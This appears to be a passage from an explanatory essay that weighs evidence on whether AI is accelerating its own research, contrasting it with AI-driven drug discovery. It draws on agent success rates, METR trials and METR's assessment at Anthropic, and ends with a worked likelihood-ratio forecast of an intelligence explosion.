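OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. This suggests that researchers value a given percentage of compute more than the same percentage of colleagues, though the question was hypothetical.

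### Which kinds of AI progress resemble drug development?

AI could also speed up its own development by designing better chips, or by building and running the factories that make them. Forethought treats these as two further feedback loops. Both are slower than the software loop, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design must first be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build and equip.

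The drug record is most relevant to chip production. Like a clinical trial, a factory needs permits, specialised suppliers and physical work done in a set order. Chip design is more like designing a drug molecule, because the early work is on a computer and the slow part comes afterwards. For both, though, the chip industry's own history is a better guide than medicine, because chip engineers understand their product far better than biologists understand the body. The drug record has almost no bearing on how long software tests take.

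| What researchers want to know | Usual wait for an answer | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formal proof valid? | Often seconds | Anyone with the proof-checking program |
| Does this change improve a small model? | Hours to days | Anyone with the code and enough chips |
| Is this new frontier model better? | Up to three months or more of training | The company first, and outsiders after release |
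| Does this drug work in Phase II? | About 2.8 years | The company and regulators |
| Will this drug win approval? | Nine or ten years from the first human trial | Regulators |

In ten years, an AI company could complete 40 three-month training runs, learning from each before starting the next. A drug company could take one molecule through trials in the same time.

Some AI drug models disappointed before any patient was involved. AlphaFold 3 placed molecules poorly in unfamiliar proteins, and models of the cell were less accurate than simple addition. A sceptic could argue that if AI generally struggles with cases unlike its training data, it might also struggle to invent new algorithms. That is a better argument than pointing to slow trials, because the weakness could affect both fields. But those were specialised models trained on scarce biological data, and AI companies can produce their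 own data about AI research by running more experiments. Chan and colleagues note that agents can quickly test a change and see whether it helped, while in biology they may have to rely on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. AI's recent results in mathematics also make it hard to believe that AI is generally unable to solve new problems.

### Mathematics that outsiders could check within a day

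On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

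That is roughly 325 papers that people can check without trusting OpenAI or following every step of the argument, because a computer verifies the steps. A mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says. The other 400 or so need careful human readers, who will take much longer. Even so, one day is extremely fast by the standards of medicine. Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 two years after announcing it and still hasn't said which criterion the drug missed.

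The release also included a count of attempts, which drug companies rarely give. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9% of them. When OpenAI published solutions to ten difficult problems in August, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many others it had tried and failed to solve.

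A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that a model proved it without using someone else's ideas. In September OpenAI announced that its model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the result led to questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, much like the dispute over Claude's viral repeats.

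AI research is harder to check than mathematics because its results are usually noisy measurements, and an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. But most of its tests take hours or months, so its pace is much closer to that of mathematics than medicine.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its main economic effects to take decades. They separate three processes: improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. The first can happen quickly while the other two remain slow.

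One of their examples is a model that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked very accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. This is a form of data leakage, and nobody would have known how much it mattered without testing the model on real patients.

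The drug record fits their account of medicine very well, since faster design did not shorten the trials. The account is less convincing for AI research, where the developer, the user and the tester often work in the same building. OpenAI's researchers can use their own tools without waiting for an outside buyer. By October 2026 the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August.

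Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research output means more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they see no sign that the number of important new ideas is growing as fast, partly because researchers crowd into popular topics. Automated researchers could make the crowding worse. Forethought would answer that r already accounts for wasted effort, because it measures how much software improved for a given increase in research, including the useless research. That answer holds only if automated researchers waste no more effort than people do.

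The two sides disagree less about medicine. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even AI far better than people at most things might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Someone can therefore consistently expect an explosion in software while expecting new medicines to keep arriving slowly.

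### Do AI laboratories exaggerate as drug companies did?

Recursion promised 100 drugs and has none, so it is natural to be suspicious when an AI company reports that its own research is accelerating. But drug companies' figures for months saved and compounds made have mostly held up. Their forecasts of drugs in trials or on the market have not, because they assumed that faster early work would soon lead to more drugs reaching those stages.

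AI laboratories also report a great deal of early activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But OpenAI wrote that progress as a whole probably wouldn't keep up with these measures, and Anthropic called its figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

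OpenAI's newer figures, from November 2026, are more useful because they measure whether agents complete their tasks. The table shows how often agents did so without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends greatly on the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. As EconoTimes notes, OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

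Such a change could double the success rate with no improvement in the agents. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and researchers increase the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72%, the success rate rises from 23% to 46%. But OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and more complex work, so the tasks have probably become harder, and the figures may understate the agents' improvement. Still, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed in the six months before the September report needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

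Among programmers outside the laboratories, AI has increased activity much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that it raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. The gap is wider in drug discovery, where a much larger pipeline has not yet led to more approvals.

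### The developer trial that found a slowdown

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

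The tools dated from early 2025, and the result was soon outdated. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much.

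METR has since tried to avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models on one task with an easily measured result, so it shows how quickly the tools are improving, not how much faster AI makes research as a whole.

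The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity. Anthropic relied partly on such a survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

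### What METR found at Anthropic

The best check on a laboratory's claims so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

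METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

These results surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Forecasters made the same kind of error about olympiad mathematics.

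Anthropic had not inflated its figures. In August its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the private version was less definite, and that METR used its figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. That agrees with the public statement, though METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An AI company may have reasons to understate its acceleration, since a high figure can trigger its safety commitments and attract regulators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Drug companies seldom have a reason to play down good news, so their habit of exaggerating is a poor guide to AI companies' claims.

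The estimate still has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. Models could improve twice as fast on those tasks but more slowly on the untidy work that makes up much of a job, just as drug models improved on benchmarks but not on unfamiliar proteins.

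Even a true doubling of the rate of progress would not be an explosion, because about two years of progress at the old rate would take one, with people still choosing what to work on. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

### How far should the drug record move a forecast?

A likelihood ratio can show how much the evidence should count. The rule is

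new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose you initially give a 30% chance to a software-driven intelligence explosion by 2036, and a 30% chance to 50 years' worth of medical progress by then. The evidence is the drug record up to December 2026, which includes no full approval for a new AI-designed molecule and a Phase II success rate that looks ordinary. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

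| | Software-driven explosion | Medical revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of this drug record if it is coming | 76% | 50% |
| Chance of this drug record if it is not | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| New probability | 29% | 21% |

The explosion column hardly changes because trials would have been slow whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. It drops a little because AI's weaknesses in biology might reflect a more general weakness. The medical column changes more because a revolution within ten years would probably require much better predictions of what works in patients, and there should be early signs of them by now. But most of the drugs with results come from old software, so the record would not be very surprising even if a revolution were coming.

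Someone who thinks a medical revolution could come only through an intelligence explosion should lower their forecast for the revolution less than others should, because the explosion remains about as likely as before.

You may disagree with these numbers, but only an extreme assumption would make the drug record important to a forecast of an intelligence explosion. To lower the forecast from 30% to 20%, you would have to think the record about 1.7 times as likely if no explosion is coming as if one is. It is hard to see why the outcomes of trials that mostly began before 2024 would depend so strongly on how well AI can improve its own code.

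Direct evidence about AI research can change the estimate much more. If METR's findings at Anthropic are twice as likely in a world heading for an intelligence explosion as in one that isn't, they raise the probability of an explosion from 29% to 45%. A reader worried about the missing evidence might use a ratio of 1.5 instead, which gives 38%, still a rise of nine percentage points, compared with a change of one point from the whole drug record.
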